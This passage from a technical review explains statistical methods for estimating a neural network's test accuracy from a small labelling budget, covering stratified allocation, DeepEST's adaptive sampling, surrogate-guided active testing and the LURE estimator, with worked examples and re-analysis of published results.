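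A tester with a few hundred labels also could not obtain the results in the calibrated rows. Fogliato and colleagues calibrated the predictions on a randomly chosen, fully labelled half of each dataset and estimated accuracy on the other half. For CIFAR-10, this would require thousands of labels beyond the budget, unless the tester had earlier data from the same source.

Across all 34 tasks, proportional allocation with the network's own confidence was never more than 2% worse than random sampling, a difference small enough to be simulation noise. Neyman allocation with the same confidence was worse than random sampling on 14 tasks, by up to 38%. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, Neyman allocation gave too few labels to the most confident stratum, which still contained many errors. On Stanford Cars, where the most confident predictions were almost all correct, it nearly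 doubled the precision of random sampling.

They also compared the stratified average with a difference estimator, which uses predictions for the unlabelled inputs as well. With calibrated predictions and a random sample, the difference estimator helped about as much as proportional stratification did, but it added almost nothing when used within strata.

These results held less well on data from new places. Fogliato and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images from wildlife cameras and tested it on cameras it had not seen. Neyman allocation generally did worse there than proportional allocation, and often worse than random sampling. The hospital with a foreign supplier's network is in a similar position. Fogliato and colleagues advise always stratifying with proportional allocation, and using Neyman allocation only when the predictions are well calibrated.

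Strata and importance weights can also work together. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro gave each stratum its proportional share of the labels, then sampled likely errors more heavily within it. On MNIST with 100 labels, the relative efficiency was 9.0, against 7.8 for importance sampling alone. On CIFAR-10, with strata based on brightness, it was 1.7 against 1.1 at 200 labels, but both methods reached 1.6 at 750. They searched over several settings and report selected ones, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

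### Choose the next stratum as labels arrive

A tester who does not know the standard deviations can estimate them during the test. One more label in stratum h lowers the variance of the estimate by

Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ − Wₕ²Sₕ²/(nₕ+1) = Wₕ²Sₕ²/(nₕ(nₕ+1))

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that, if the standard deviations are known, always labelling where this reduction is largest gives the best possible allocation at every budget. The reductions within a stratum shrink with each label, so taking the largest one available never rules out a larger one later. Gradient-based sampling, which Guerriero and colleagues included in *DeepSample*, follows almost the same rule, but uses the slope of the variance, Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ², to choose the stratum for each new label.

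This method can fail when the tester estimates Sₕ from very few labels. If the tester labels two inputs from the easy stratum of the example pool, there is a 98% chance that the network classified both correctly. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the stratum never gets another label, and the estimated accuracy is about 97.0%.

Morikawa and colleagues measured this effect on online comments, which they divided into five strata of about equal size by a text classifier's confidence. The classifier's error rate fell from 31.2% in the least confident stratum to 2.1% in the most confident. With budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels, the greedy rule had between 1.8 and 34 times the mean squared error of the ideal Neyman allocation. Labelling equal numbers per stratum, which is practically proportional allocation here, had at most 1.21 times the ideal allocation's mean squared error.

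The paper's own method, TS-Neyman, keeps a range of plausible variances for each stratum and draws one value at random from each range. It then labels an input from the stratum where, given those values, another label would most reduce the estimate's error. A stratum with few labels has a wide range, so it sometimes draws a high value and gets another label. The method's error stayed within about 8% of the ideal. It needs each label before it can choose the next input.

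### Number of strata, minimums and pilot samples

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that more strata generally increase precision, but each added stratum soon helps little. If the error probabilities were spread evenly over a range, cutting it into H equal strata would divide the variance of p within strata by H². Five strata would remove 96% of the variance and ten would remove 99%. Too many strata also leave too few labels in each. In one of Liu, Zou and colleagues' datasets, ten score groups in each of four task categories made 40 strata. With 100 labels, 30 strata got only two labels each, and five score groups per category gave a lower error. For a few hundred labels, five to ten strata seem enough.

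One label per stratum is enough for an unbiased estimate, and two are needed to estimate its variance. More are needed when errors are rare, since even ten labels from the easy stratum contain no error 90% of the time. In one of Morikawa and colleagues' tests, raising the starting number of labels from two to five per stratum removed nearly all the greedy rule's loss, but that test used quantities with bell-shaped and uniform distributions rather than rare errors.

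For Neyman allocation without labels, the tester can predict Sₕ from the error probabilities. If their average in the stratum is p̄, the predicted variance is

p̄(1−p̄) = the average of p(1−p) + the variance of p

*DeepSample* uses only the spread of the signal within the stratum and leaves out the first term. A stratum in which every input has a 30% chance of error has no spread in the signal and would get almost no labels, although its errors are highly variable. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library with a sampler for both allocations. Its Neyman option also uses the spread of the predicted labels, so a tester should check what that option calculates before giving it probabilities.

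Even the full formula depends on how well the judge's probabilities are calibrated. Liu, Zou and colleagues applied it to 19 question-answering systems, labelling 250 of each system's 1,000 answers. Compared with proportional allocation, the mean squared error ranged from 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher. In the worst case, the judge gave answers in the top stratum a probability of almost 1 of being good, so the formula cut that stratum's labels from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77% of the stratum's answers. Softening the judge's probabilities with a temperature of 2 reduced the error in 20 of 27 comparisons, and sharpening them increased it in 26.

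The tester can estimate the variances from a pilot sample of the pool instead of using predicted ones, but reusing the pilot labels to estimate accuracy creates a bias. Suppose a tester labels 20 easy inputs and labels another 130 only if at least one of the 20 is an error. An estimate of zero errors is then never corrected, while the extra labels tend to lower an estimate that started too high. On average, the tester estimates the easy error rate as 0.3% instead of 1%, which makes the estimated accuracy of the example pool about 0.6 points too high. In Liu, Zou and colleagues' experiments such a bias reached 1.8 points. The tester can avoid it by using the pilot labels only for the pilot inputs themselves and estimating the rest of the stratum from the later labels, but with proportional allocation this raised the mean squared error by about 19%.

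The pilots used at least a fifth of the labels and seldom improved the estimates enough to make up for it. When all labels counted equally within a stratum, allocation learned from the pilot did worse than allocation from the scores alone for all 19 systems. Averaging the two allocations did better than using the scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of the eight preference comparisons. Using labelled data from an earlier test on similar inputs instead of a pilot avoids the bias and leaves all the new labels for the estimate.

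The same experiments also tested the active inference methods of Zrnic, Candès and Li, which give each input its own selection probability. The original version had a lower error than proportional strata for seven of the 19 systems, and the robust version did so for four.

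## Sample adaptively with DeepEST

Engineers can add the inputs that a network gets wrong in an accuracy test to its training data to improve the next version. Simple random sampling finds few such inputs when the network is accurate, about two in 200 for the 99.05% accurate MNIST network. Guerriero and colleagues designed DeepEST in 2021 to find many more errors with the same number of labels and still give an unbiased estimate of accuracy. DeepEST is a form of importance sampling in which the selection probabilities change from draw to draw.

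### Adaptive web sampling

DeepEST adapts a method for surveying populations that are hidden or unevenly spread. *Adaptive Web Sampling* (Thompson, 2006) gives the example of people at risk of HIV, whom researchers can rarely draw at random but who know one another. The researchers start with a small random sample. With probability d, they choose each further person by following a link from someone already in the sample, such as a drug-using relationship. Otherwise, they pick a new person at random. They can also let the choice depend on what they have learned, for instance by following links only from people who inject drugs.

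The same design works for counting waterfowl from the air. When observers see many birds in one plot, they are more likely to survey the plots next to it, because birds gather in flocks. Thompson simulated this with counts of blue-winged teal on a refuge divided into 50 plots, of which the observers could survey 20. The best results came from choosing 13 or 14 of the 20 plots at random at the start and following links for most of the rest, which gave a relative efficiency of about 1.75.

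Errors in an accurate network are also rare, and Guerriero and colleagues expected them to occur in clusters.

### The algorithm

The tester chooses an error signal and a threshold for it, then draws the inputs one at a time:

1. Draw the first input at random from the whole pool and label it.
2. For each later draw, use the weights described below with probability r = 0.8. Otherwise draw at random from the inputs not yet sampled.
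3. Never draw the same input twice, and stop after n labels.

Each pair of inputs i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ. It equals the error signal of j if the signal of i is past the threshold, and zero if it is not. With m inputs already sampled, the probability of drawing input i next is

qᵢ = r × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σₕ Σⱼ wₕⱼ + (1−r)/(N−m)

where j runs over the sampled inputs and h over the unsampled ones.

This formula is simpler than it looks. Call an input flagged if its signal is past the threshold. Every flagged candidate has the same total weight, namely the sum of the signals of the sampled inputs, and every other candidate has a total weight of zero. The common total cancels. A weighted draw is therefore a uniform draw from the flagged inputs that remain, and if there are M of these,

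- a flagged input has q = r/M + (1−r)/(N−m)
- any other input has q = (1−r)/(N−m)

DeepEST has four variants. The confidence variant flags inputs with a confidence below 0.7. The DSA variant, which uses distance-based surprise, flags inputs whose DSA is more than two standard deviations above the average. The LSA variant, which uses likelihood-based surprise, flags inputs whose LSA is above the average plus the variance. This threshold is an odd choice, because multiplying every LSA value by the same number would change which inputs exceed it. The combined variant rescales DSA to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies confidence by 1 minus the rescaled DSA, and flags inputs where the product is below 0.7. Since the product cannot exceed the confidence, the combined variant flags every input that the confidence variant flags, and usually more. For example, an input with a confidence of 0.9 and a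 rescaled DSA of 0.3 has a product of 0.63, so only the combined variant flags it.

On a very accurate network, the flagged inputs may run out before the labels do, and the formula for q then gives 0/0. Thompson's original method handles this case. When no links are left to follow, it draws the next input uniformly, so q is 1/(N−m).

### Why the estimate is unbiased

After each draw, the tester calculates a separate estimate of the pool's error rate R. If s is the set of inputs sampled before step k, and the tester draws input i at that step, the step estimate is

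zₖ = (1/N) × (Σ eⱼ + eᵢ/qᵢ)

with the sum running over s. The sum counts the errors already found. The last term estimates how many errors remain among the unsampled inputs.

To see that zₖ is unbiased, take s as given. The next draw picks each unsampled input i with probability qᵢ, so the average of the last term is

Σ qᵢ × eᵢ/qᵢ = Σ eᵢ

over all unsampled inputs. Adding the errors in s gives the total number of errors in the pool, and dividing by N gives R. This holds for every possible s, so it also holds on average over all of them. The only requirement is that every unsampled input has a positive q, which the random draws ensure.

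The first draw is uniform, so z₁ is simply e for that input. The final estimate of the error rate is the average of the n step estimates, and the estimated accuracy is

θ̂ = 1 − (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)/n

A single step estimate can be wildly wrong. Take the example pool of 9,000 easy and 1,000 hard inputs, and suppose that the threshold flags exactly the hard ones. After 100 draws, the tester might have labelled 82 hard and 18 easy inputs and found 25 errors, all on hard inputs. The next draw has three possible results:

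| Next input | Probability | Step estimate of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 75.3% | 0.25% |
| Error on a hard input | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| Error on an easy input | 0.18% | 495% |

The three estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to 3.9%, the true error rate. With 200 labels, one error on an easy input raises the final estimate of the error rate by about 2.5 percentage points. The increase can't be larger than that because one draw in five is uniform, so the importance weight is never above 5.

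The step estimates are not independent, since each depends on the earlier draws, but they are uncorrelated. Whatever happened before step k, the average of zₖ is still R, so a high estimate at one step says nothing about whether the next will be high. The variance of the final estimate is therefore the sum of the step variances divided by n². Thompson uses the same fact to show that

Σ (zₖ − R̂)² / (n(n−1))

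is an unbiased estimate of that variance, where R̂ is the average of the steps.

DeepEST leaves out the part of Thompson's method that stops the estimate, an average of the steps, from depending on the order in which the inputs were drawn. The order adds no information about the pool beyond what the inputs provide, so Thompson averages the estimate over all the orders in which the design could have drawn the same inputs, weighting each by its probability. This needs no extra labels and cannot increase the variance. Beyond about ten inputs there are too many orders to list, so he samples 10,000 of them by computer. The gain was substantial in the waterfowl survey, which covered 20 of only 50 plots. With 200 inputs from a pool of 10,000, the selection probabilities usually change little during the test, so the gain should be smaller unless the flagged inputs run out.

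### What is adaptive about DeepEST

Thompson calls a design adaptive if it depends on the values observed in the sample, such as the number of birds in a plot or whether a person injects drugs. For a classifier, the value is whether it misclassified the input. Guerriero and colleagues describe DeepEST in these terms, writing that the inputs selected so far may give hints about where to find other errors.

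The published algorithm cannot use such hints. Its weights depend only on the error signal and the threshold, both of which the tester knows for every input before labelling any, so finding an error does not make similar inputs more likely to be sampled next. Guerriero's 2022 thesis and Guerriero and colleagues' *DeepSample* define DeepEST's weights the same way. DeepEST is adaptive only in the weaker sense that removing sampled inputs from the pool changes the probabilities of those that remain.

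A tester can therefore draw all 200 inputs first, record each q, and send the whole list to the annotators at once.

The indices in the definition of the weights could also mean that the threshold applies to the sampled input instead of the candidate. Under this reading, the weighted draws would favour unsampled inputs in proportion to their signal, again without using labels. The published error counts fit the first reading better. On the 99.05% accurate MNIST network, the confidence variant found an average of 44.57 errors over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.68. This suggests that nearly every run labelled all the inputs with a confidence below 0.7, and that the count varied only because of a few random draws among the rest.

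To make the method fully adaptive, a tester could link each misclassified input to the unsampled inputs with the most similar activations and follow those links when sampling. The estimate would remain unbiased, because the proof holds even if q depends on earlier labels, as long as q is known and positive at each draw. The extra effort would be worthwhile only if errors cluster in ways that the signal does not already capture, and the tester would have to wait for each label before drawing the next input.

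### Errors found and precision

Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five combinations of network and dataset, each with a pool of 10,000 test images. They drew 200 inputs with each method and repeated this 30 times. CN5, LeNet5 and CN12 are small networks, and VGG16 is a larger standard design. The first table gives the average number of errors found.

| Network (accuracy) | Random | Confidence | DSA | LSA | Combined | Errors in pool |
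|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST (99.05%) | 1.9 | 44.6 | 30.2 | 22.4 | 11.9 | 95 |
| LeNet5, MNIST (98.68%) | 2.8 | 65.1 | 37.6 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 132 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 (80.66%) | 37.9 | 106.1 | 98.3 | 38.1 | 70.8 | 1,934 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 (93.59%) | 12.6 | 85.0 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 | 641 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 (70.48%) | 57.3 | 131.2 | 78.2 | 67.5 | 108.7 | 2,952 |

The second table gives the relative efficiency against random sampling. (The caption of the original comparison swaps the symbols for the two measures. The figures here follow the definitions in the text, which agree with the error counts.)

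| Network | Confidence | DSA | LSA | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST | 0.81 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 16.8 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

On every network, the confidence variant found the most errors but was less precise than random sampling. This is possible because most of the errors it finds carry little weight. On CIFAR-100, all four variants were less precise than random sampling.

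The combined variant did far better on MNIST, probably because it flags more inputs. The confidence variant seems to have flagged a small group containing about 44 of CN5's 95 errors, leaving more than half the errors with the highest possible weight. If the combined variant flagged about 1,300 inputs, including all 95 errors, we would expect it to find about 12 errors in 200 labels and have a relative efficiency of about 7.6, both close to the measured figures.

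Guerriero and colleagues report in their abstract that DeepEST's precision is close to that of earlier methods and often better, and that it finds 5 to 30 times as many errors. DeepEST found at least five times as many errors as random sampling in nine of the 20 combinations of variant and network. Eight of these are on MNIST, and the ninth is the confidence variant on VGG16 with CIFAR-10. In the other 11, it found between 1.0 and 2.8 times as many. It was more precise than random sampling in seven combinations, and in the worst case its mean squared error was seven times as high. Both parts of the claim, about precision and about errors found, hold in only five combinations, all on MNIST.

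The paper also counts wins, where one method beats another on both precision and the number of errors found. Random sampling never wins against DeepEST, even on CIFAR-100, where it was more precise than every DeepEST variant, because it found fewer errors. The wins don't matter to a tester who needs only the accuracy, since they also depend on errors found.

The comparison also included cross-entropy sampling, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its relative efficiency was between 0.83 and 1.05 on four of the networks and 2.5 on LeNet5, whereas Li and colleagues had measured 1.4 to 2.7.

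### What 30 repetitions can show

If the errors of the runs follow a bell curve, a mean squared error estimated from 30 runs has a standard deviation of √(2/30), or 26%, of its true value. A relative efficiency divides one such estimate by another, so it varies even more. For two equally good methods, 95% of the measured ratios fall between 0.48 and 2.07. Ten of the 20 values in the table lie in this range. Measuring a relative efficiency to within 10% takes about 1,700 runs.

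We can remove part of this uncertainty, because the true mean squared error of random sampling is known to be θ(1−θ)/n. The spread of the error counts shows that the random samples were unlucky on some networks. On LeNet5, their mean squared error was about 1.6 times the theoretical value, which made every other method look better than it was. Using the theoretical value instead gives these relative efficiencies:

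| Network | Confidence | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST | 0.66 | 6.4 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 0.39 | 10.3 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 0.46 | 2.1 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

The range expected for a method only as good as random sampling narrows to 0.64–1.79. The confidence variant is now clearly worse than random sampling on four networks, and its result on CN5 is just inside the range. The combined variant is clearly better on both MNIST networks, apparently better on CN12, and probably worse on the two VGG16 networks. Cross-entropy sampling's best result falls from 2.5 to 1.5, a value that could be due to chance.

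Even these ranges are too narrow for DeepEST, because its errors do not follow a bell curve. Sampling one misclassified input from outside the flagged group moves the estimate by 2.5 points. The combined variant's typical error on CN5 was less than 0.3 points, so none of its 30 runs can have contained such an input. If one run had, the published relative efficiency would have been about 2 instead of 7.9.

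This may have been luck. The 30 runs made about 1,200 uniform draws in total. If ten of the 95 errors were outside the flagged group, there would be a 30% chance that none of those draws included any of the ten. In that case, the true relative efficiency would be only about 1.6.

### Smaller and larger budgets

Guerriero and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels on the most and least accurate networks. On CN5, the combined variant's advantage in precision over random sampling was largest at the smallest budgets. With more labels, the two had similar mean squared errors. If the method were really six times as efficient, we would expect its advantage to grow with more labels, since both variances shrink at about the same rate and DeepEST also gains from having labelled much of the flagged group. Rare errors outside that group could explain the pattern, because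 30 runs are more likely to include some of them when each run has 800 labels.

The confidence variant found the most errors on CN5 at small budgets, but its count then levelled off, and the DSA variant found more at 400 and 800 labels. The levelling off also suggests that the inputs below 0.7 confidence had run out.

With 50 and 100 labels on CIFAR-100, random sampling and cross-entropy sampling were more precise than the combined variant. From 200 labels on, random sampling and DeepEST kept improving, but the estimates from cross-entropy sampling drifted away from the true accuracy, which suggests a bias that more labels do not remove. Guerriero and colleagues attribute DeepEST's weaker results here to the number of errors, since a method for rare populations helps less when the network gets 30% of its inputs wrong. The network's many confident errors probably matter at least as much, because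 DeepEST gives each of them a weight of almost 5.

### Nine more networks

Guerriero (2022), in *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers*, ran DeepEST again on nine other networks, three for each dataset, with 200 labels and 30 repetitions. These networks were less accurate, with error rates in the random samples from about 5% on MNIST to over 40% on CIFAR-100. Dividing the mean squared error of random sampling by that of each variant gives these relative efficiencies:

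| Dataset | Confidence, three networks | Combined, three networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.86, 0.31, 0.65 | 0.98, 0.55, 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55, 1.8, 0.37 | 1.0, 2.3, 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.23, 0.76, 0.46 | 0.13, 0.54, 1.3 |

The large gains reported in 2021 did not recur. The combined variant had a median of about 1, and the confidence variant was worse than random sampling on eight of the nine networks. The lowest value, 0.13, is partly due to chance, because random sampling's mean squared error on that network was only about half its theoretical value. In Guerriero's statistical tests, random sampling and the combined variant did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the truth. The variants still found more errors than random sampling. On the three MNIST networks, for example, the confidence variant found 71 to 87 errors, while random sampling found 11 to 19.

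Like Li and colleagues, he also trained versions of an MNIST network on data in which two digits had swapped labels. On these three networks, the combined variant's mean squared error was 2.8 to 6.5 times that of random sampling, while cross-entropy sampling did well, with a relative efficiency of 1.4 to 2.2.

When Guerriero simulated a full cycle of monitoring and retraining in the same thesis, he measured accuracy with random sampling because he needed an accurate estimate and did not need to find many errors. *DeepSample* later found DeepEST to be among the least precise of the methods it compared.

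### Use fewer weighted draws

Much of the lost precision comes from setting r = 0.8, which uses most of the labels on flagged inputs. Guerriero and colleagues recommend tuning r before using DeepEST on other networks. The next table compares different values of r for 200 labels from the example pool. It ignores the small changes in the pool during the test and assumes the threshold flags exactly the 1,000 hard inputs.

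| r | Hard inputs labelled | Errors found | Weight of an easy input | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random sampling) | 20 | 8 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 74 | 23 | 1.4 | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 34 | 2 | 1.71 |
| 0.8 | 164 | 50 | 5 | 0.80 |

With r = 0.8, DeepEST finds six times as many errors as random sampling, but its accuracy estimate is less precise. With r = 0.3, it finds three times as many errors and needs about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. This setting gives 37% of the labels to the hard inputs, close to the 38% that the square-root rule recommends. Thompson's best waterfowl surveys also chose about two-thirds of their plots at random.

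The best value of r depends on how many errors the signal misses. A tester with labelled data from the same source can use them to choose r, as for any mixture with uniform sampling. Without such data, r = 0.5 is a reasonable compromise for someone who also wants errors for retraining, since it keeps every weight at or below 2.

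## Guide the sampling with a second model

A lower r limits the harm that confident errors do to DeepEST's estimate, but it does not help the tester find them. When a network is 99% confident in a wrong answer, its confidence gives no sign of the error, but a second model may reveal it by favouring another class. Kossen and colleagues built active testing on this idea in 2021. Their second model, the surrogate, predicts the true label of every input in the pool. The tester then samples most heavily where those predictions imply that the network is wrong.

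### From predicted labels to selection probabilities

For each input, the surrogate gives a probability to every class. When the tester is estimating accuracy, the expected error is 1 minus the surrogate's probability for the class the network predicted. Suppose the network classifies an image as a cat with 99% confidence, but the surrogate gives "cat" a probability of only 0.4. The expected error is 1% based on the network's own confidence and 60% based on the surrogate, so using the surrogate makes the image 60 times as likely to be drawn.

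The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the surrogate on labelled data, usually the network's own training set.
2. Calculate the expected error of every unlabelled input in the pool.
3. Draw one input with probability proportional to its expected error, and label it.
4. Retrain the surrogate with the new label if this is affordable, and return to step 2 until the budget is spent.

Kossen and colleagues also set a minimum selection probability for each input, equal to a fifth of its probability under uniform sampling. Like mixing in a share of uniform draws, this minimum keeps any importance weight from rising much above 5.

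A tester who retrains the surrogate after every label has to wait for each annotation before drawing the next input. Training the surrogate only once lets the tester draw all the inputs beforehand, as with DeepEST.

The surrogate can be larger and slower than the tested network, since it has to run only during the test. Kossen and colleagues want the surrogate to be accurate, to have well-calibrated probabilities, and to make different mistakes from the network. The tested network can also be its own surrogate, in which case the expected error is 1 minus its confidence. They advise against this unless there is good reason to trust the network's confidence.

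Most of their experiments estimate a different quantity from accuracy, the average cross-entropy loss. (It has nothing to do with the cross-entropy sampling of Li and colleagues.) The loss on an input is −log f(y), where f(y) is the probability the network gave to the true class y. It is 0.01 if the network gave that class 99% and 4.6 if it gave it 1%, so confident errors dominate the average. If the surrogate gives class y the probability π(y), the expected loss is

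−Σ π(y) log f(y)

with the sum running over the classes. When the network is its own surrogate, this is the entropy of its predictions.

### Weights for sampling without replacement

Active testing never labels the same input twice, so the Hansen–Hurwitz weight 1/(Nq) biases the estimate. If two inputs are drawn uniformly from a pool of five, the first gets a weight of 1, but the second has q = 1/4 and gets a weight of 1/(5 × 1/4) = 0.8, even though the sampling favoured no input. The estimated error rate would on average be only 0.9 times the true one.

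Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that avoid this bias. Their levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) is

R̂ = (1/n) Σ vₖeₖ

where eₖ is the error on the k-th input drawn, qₖ is the probability with which it was drawn at that step, and

vₖ = 1 + (N−n)/(N−k) × [1/((N−k+1)qₖ) − 1]

Before draw k, N−k+1 inputs are left, so a uniform draw picks each with probability qₖ = 1/(N−k+1). The bracket is then zero and every weight is 1, so LURE with uniform draws is simple random sampling with its usual estimate. An input gets a weight below 1 if it was more likely to be drawn than under uniform sampling, and above 1 if it was less likely.

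Suppose that a surrogate gives five inputs, A to E, expected errors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The network actually errs on A and E, so the true error rate is 40%. With two labels, the weights are

v₁ = 0.25 + 0.15/q₁ and v₂ = 1/(4q₂)

If A is drawn first, it has q₁ = 0.4 and a weight of 0.625. The expected errors of the other four add up to 0.6, so B has q₂ = 0.5 and a weight of 0.5, while C, D and E each have q₂ = 1/6 and a weight of 1.5. For each possible first draw, the next table gives its weight and the estimated error rate averaged over all possible second draws.

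| First input | Probability | Weight v₁ | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (error) | 0.4 | 0.625 | 43.75% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.75 | 25% |
| C | 0.1 | 1.75 | 25% |
| D | 0.1 | 1.75 | 25% |
| E (error) | 0.1 | 1.75 | 100% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is 40%, which is the true error rate. The estimate from a single run can be far off. For example, drawing A and then E gives (0.625 + 1.5)/2, or 106%.

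The weights average 1 over repeated runs, but not necessarily in any one run. For example, when A is drawn and then B, their weights add up to 1.125 instead of 2. As with the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, the tester should therefore weight the errors and subtract the result from 1 instead of weighting the correct answers.

### Unbiased even when the surrogate learns

To see why LURE is unbiased, go back to the step estimates of DeepEST:

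zₖ = (1/N) × (errors found before step k + eₖ/qₖ)

Each zₖ has expected value R whatever happened in the earlier draws, because the selection probabilities are fixed before draw k. This holds even if the surrogate has learned from the earlier labels. But every remaining input must have a positive q, and the surrogate must not have seen the label of any input that has yet to be drawn.

LURE is a weighted average of these step estimates,

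R̂ = (1/n) Σ cₖzₖ, where cₖ = N(N−n)/((N−k)(N−k+1))

The factors cₖ add up to n and depend only on N, n and k, so the weighted average is unbiased too. The weight vₖ is the sum of the factors that multiply eₖ. The error eₖ appears in step k with the factor cₖ/(Nqₖ) and in every later step j with the factor cⱼ/N. The later factors telescope to 1 − (N−n)/(N−k), and adding cₖ/(Nqₖ) gives the formula for vₖ.

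Since the weights depend on n, the tester has to fix the labelling budget beforehand. If the tester keeps labelling until the estimate looks right, n depends on the result and the proof no longer applies.

### DeepEST's estimator is the simpler version

Farquhar and colleagues first define a simpler estimator, R_PURE, as the unweighted average of the same step estimates. DeepEST uses the same estimator, including the term for the first draw. Thompson had used these step estimates in 2006, but Farquhar and colleagues do not cite his paper and seem to have found the formula independently.

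With uniform draws, the plain average gives the k-th input a weight of 1 + (n−2k+1)/N, so early labels count for more than late ones. If a tester labels all five inputs of a small pool, the weights are 1.8, 1.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. If the model gets one of the five wrong, the estimated error rate ranges from 4% to 36% depending on when that input was drawn, even though every label is known. LURE gives each of the five inputs a weight of 1 and returns the correct 20%.

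LURE does this by giving more weight to the later steps, whose estimates are more precise because more of the pool is already known. Under uniform sampling, the variance of zₖ is proportional to (N−k)(N−k+1), and cₖ is proportional to the inverse of that variance. Weighting uncorrelated estimates by the inverse of their variances gives the most precise combined estimate. Farquhar and colleagues derive the same factors by requiring every vₖ to average 1, and they prove that LURE's variance is no higher than that of R_PURE under a mild condition on the selection probabilities.

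The improvement is negligible at the budgets considered here. With 200 inputs drawn uniformly from 10,000, R_PURE's weights fall from 1.02 to 0.98, and its variance is about 0.01% higher than LURE's. When half the pool has been drawn, its variance is 17% higher. Replacing the estimator would therefore have helped DeepEST little, because its poor results came from how it chose the inputs.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the weighted estimates with a plain average of the same actively chosen labels. On an unbalanced version of MNIST with some wrong labels, weighting removed the bias and lowered the variance. On a simple regression problem, weighting also removed the bias, but the variance was high because the selection rule was poor. They did not set out to show that active sampling beats random sampling.

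### Surrogates for networks trained on 250 images

Kossen and colleagues did make that comparison, first on small synthetic datasets and then on images. Their first image tests were a hard case, with networks trained on only 250 images. They estimated the networks' cross-entropy loss on pools of 5,000 images, using up to 1,000 labels. They used an ordinary ResNet-18 for Fashion-MNIST and, for MNIST, a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many plausible settings of its weights instead of using a single one. They repeated each experiment, including the training, about 1,000 times.

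The surrogates tested included a random forest, a much simpler model that combines the votes of many decision trees, and an ensemble of ResNet-18s trained on only the original 250 images. The retrained surrogates also learned from the test labels, over 12 rounds.

| Surrogate | Bayesian network, MNIST | ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| The tested network itself | better than random | worse than random |
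| Same design, retrained | best | better than random |
| Random forest, retrained | better than random | best |
| Ensemble, trained once | not tested | second best |

Using the tested network's own predictions to guide the sampling helped when the network was Bayesian but hurt when it was an ordinary ResNet. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the ResNet's poor estimates of its own uncertainty. The random forest was the best surrogate for the ResNet, although it needed the least compute, and they suggest this was because its mistakes differed from the ResNet's. Consistent with this, the ensemble beat a single retrained ResNet without learning from any test labels.

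Retraining could improve the surrogates unusually much here. By the end, they had learned from five times as many images as the tested networks, and the retrained ResNet's accuracy had risen from about 68–78% to 80–86%. Adding 200 new labels would improve a network trained on 50,000 images much less. The hospital would find it harder to get an initial surrogate than to retrain one, because it does not have the supplier's training images. It would need a surrogate from elsewhere, perhaps one built on a pathology foundation model.

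### Surrogates for fully trained networks

For the larger tests, Kossen and colleagues used the standard training sets and did not retrain the surrogates. They tested ResNet-18s on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with accuracies of about 93%, and a WideResNet, a wider version of the same design, on CIFAR-100, with 78–80% accuracy. Each surrogate was an ensemble of five or ten networks with the same design as the tested network, differing only in the random parts of their training. The researchers drew a new pool of 1,000 test images for each of 1,000 repetitions.

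Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to estimate cross-entropy loss with the same error on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. The savings were similar for estimating accuracy, which was tested only on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-100, the network's own entropy underestimated the loss on some images by orders of magnitude, because the network was confidently wrong about them. An ensemble helped by giving most of those images a much higher expected loss. Its estimates were less accurate than the entropy on images with a low loss, but those images contribute little to the average loss.

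They then varied the ensemble's size and the capacity of its members on CIFAR-10. Increasing either one helped, and size seemed to help more. Five ResNet-18s made a better surrogate than one ResNet-50, a deeper network. But going from five members to fifteen brought no noticeable improvement in the main CIFAR-10 experiment.

All these comparisons use the median squared error. The median doesn't measure how far off the worst half of the runs are, and when importance sampling fails, it tends to be far off in a few runs. In the example pool from the section on reweighting, when the tester sampled in proportion to p and greatly underestimated the error rate of the easy inputs, the mean squared error was about 7.5 times that of random sampling. The median squared error would have been about the same for both methods, since a typical run of either was off by 0.9 points.

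Kossen and colleagues' floor makes misses of that size unlikely, and in the same example it would reduce the factor of 7.5 to about 1.4. They also report that their conclusions hold for the average logarithm of the squared error, but the logarithm gives large misses less weight too. Their image results therefore do not give the relative efficiency used here, which depends on the mean squared error.

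### Why sampling by expected error helped

When estimating accuracy, sampling inputs in proportion to a correct error probability gives the same variance as random sampling. Kossen and colleagues sampled this way, apart from the floor, yet they needed far fewer labels than random sampling does.

Most of their results concern cross-entropy, for which the equality does not hold. Let μᵢ be the expected loss on input i, sᵢ the expected squared loss, and R the average loss over the pool. If q is proportional to μ and the surrogate's probabilities are right, the variance per label is

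V = R × (average of sᵢ/μᵢ) − R²

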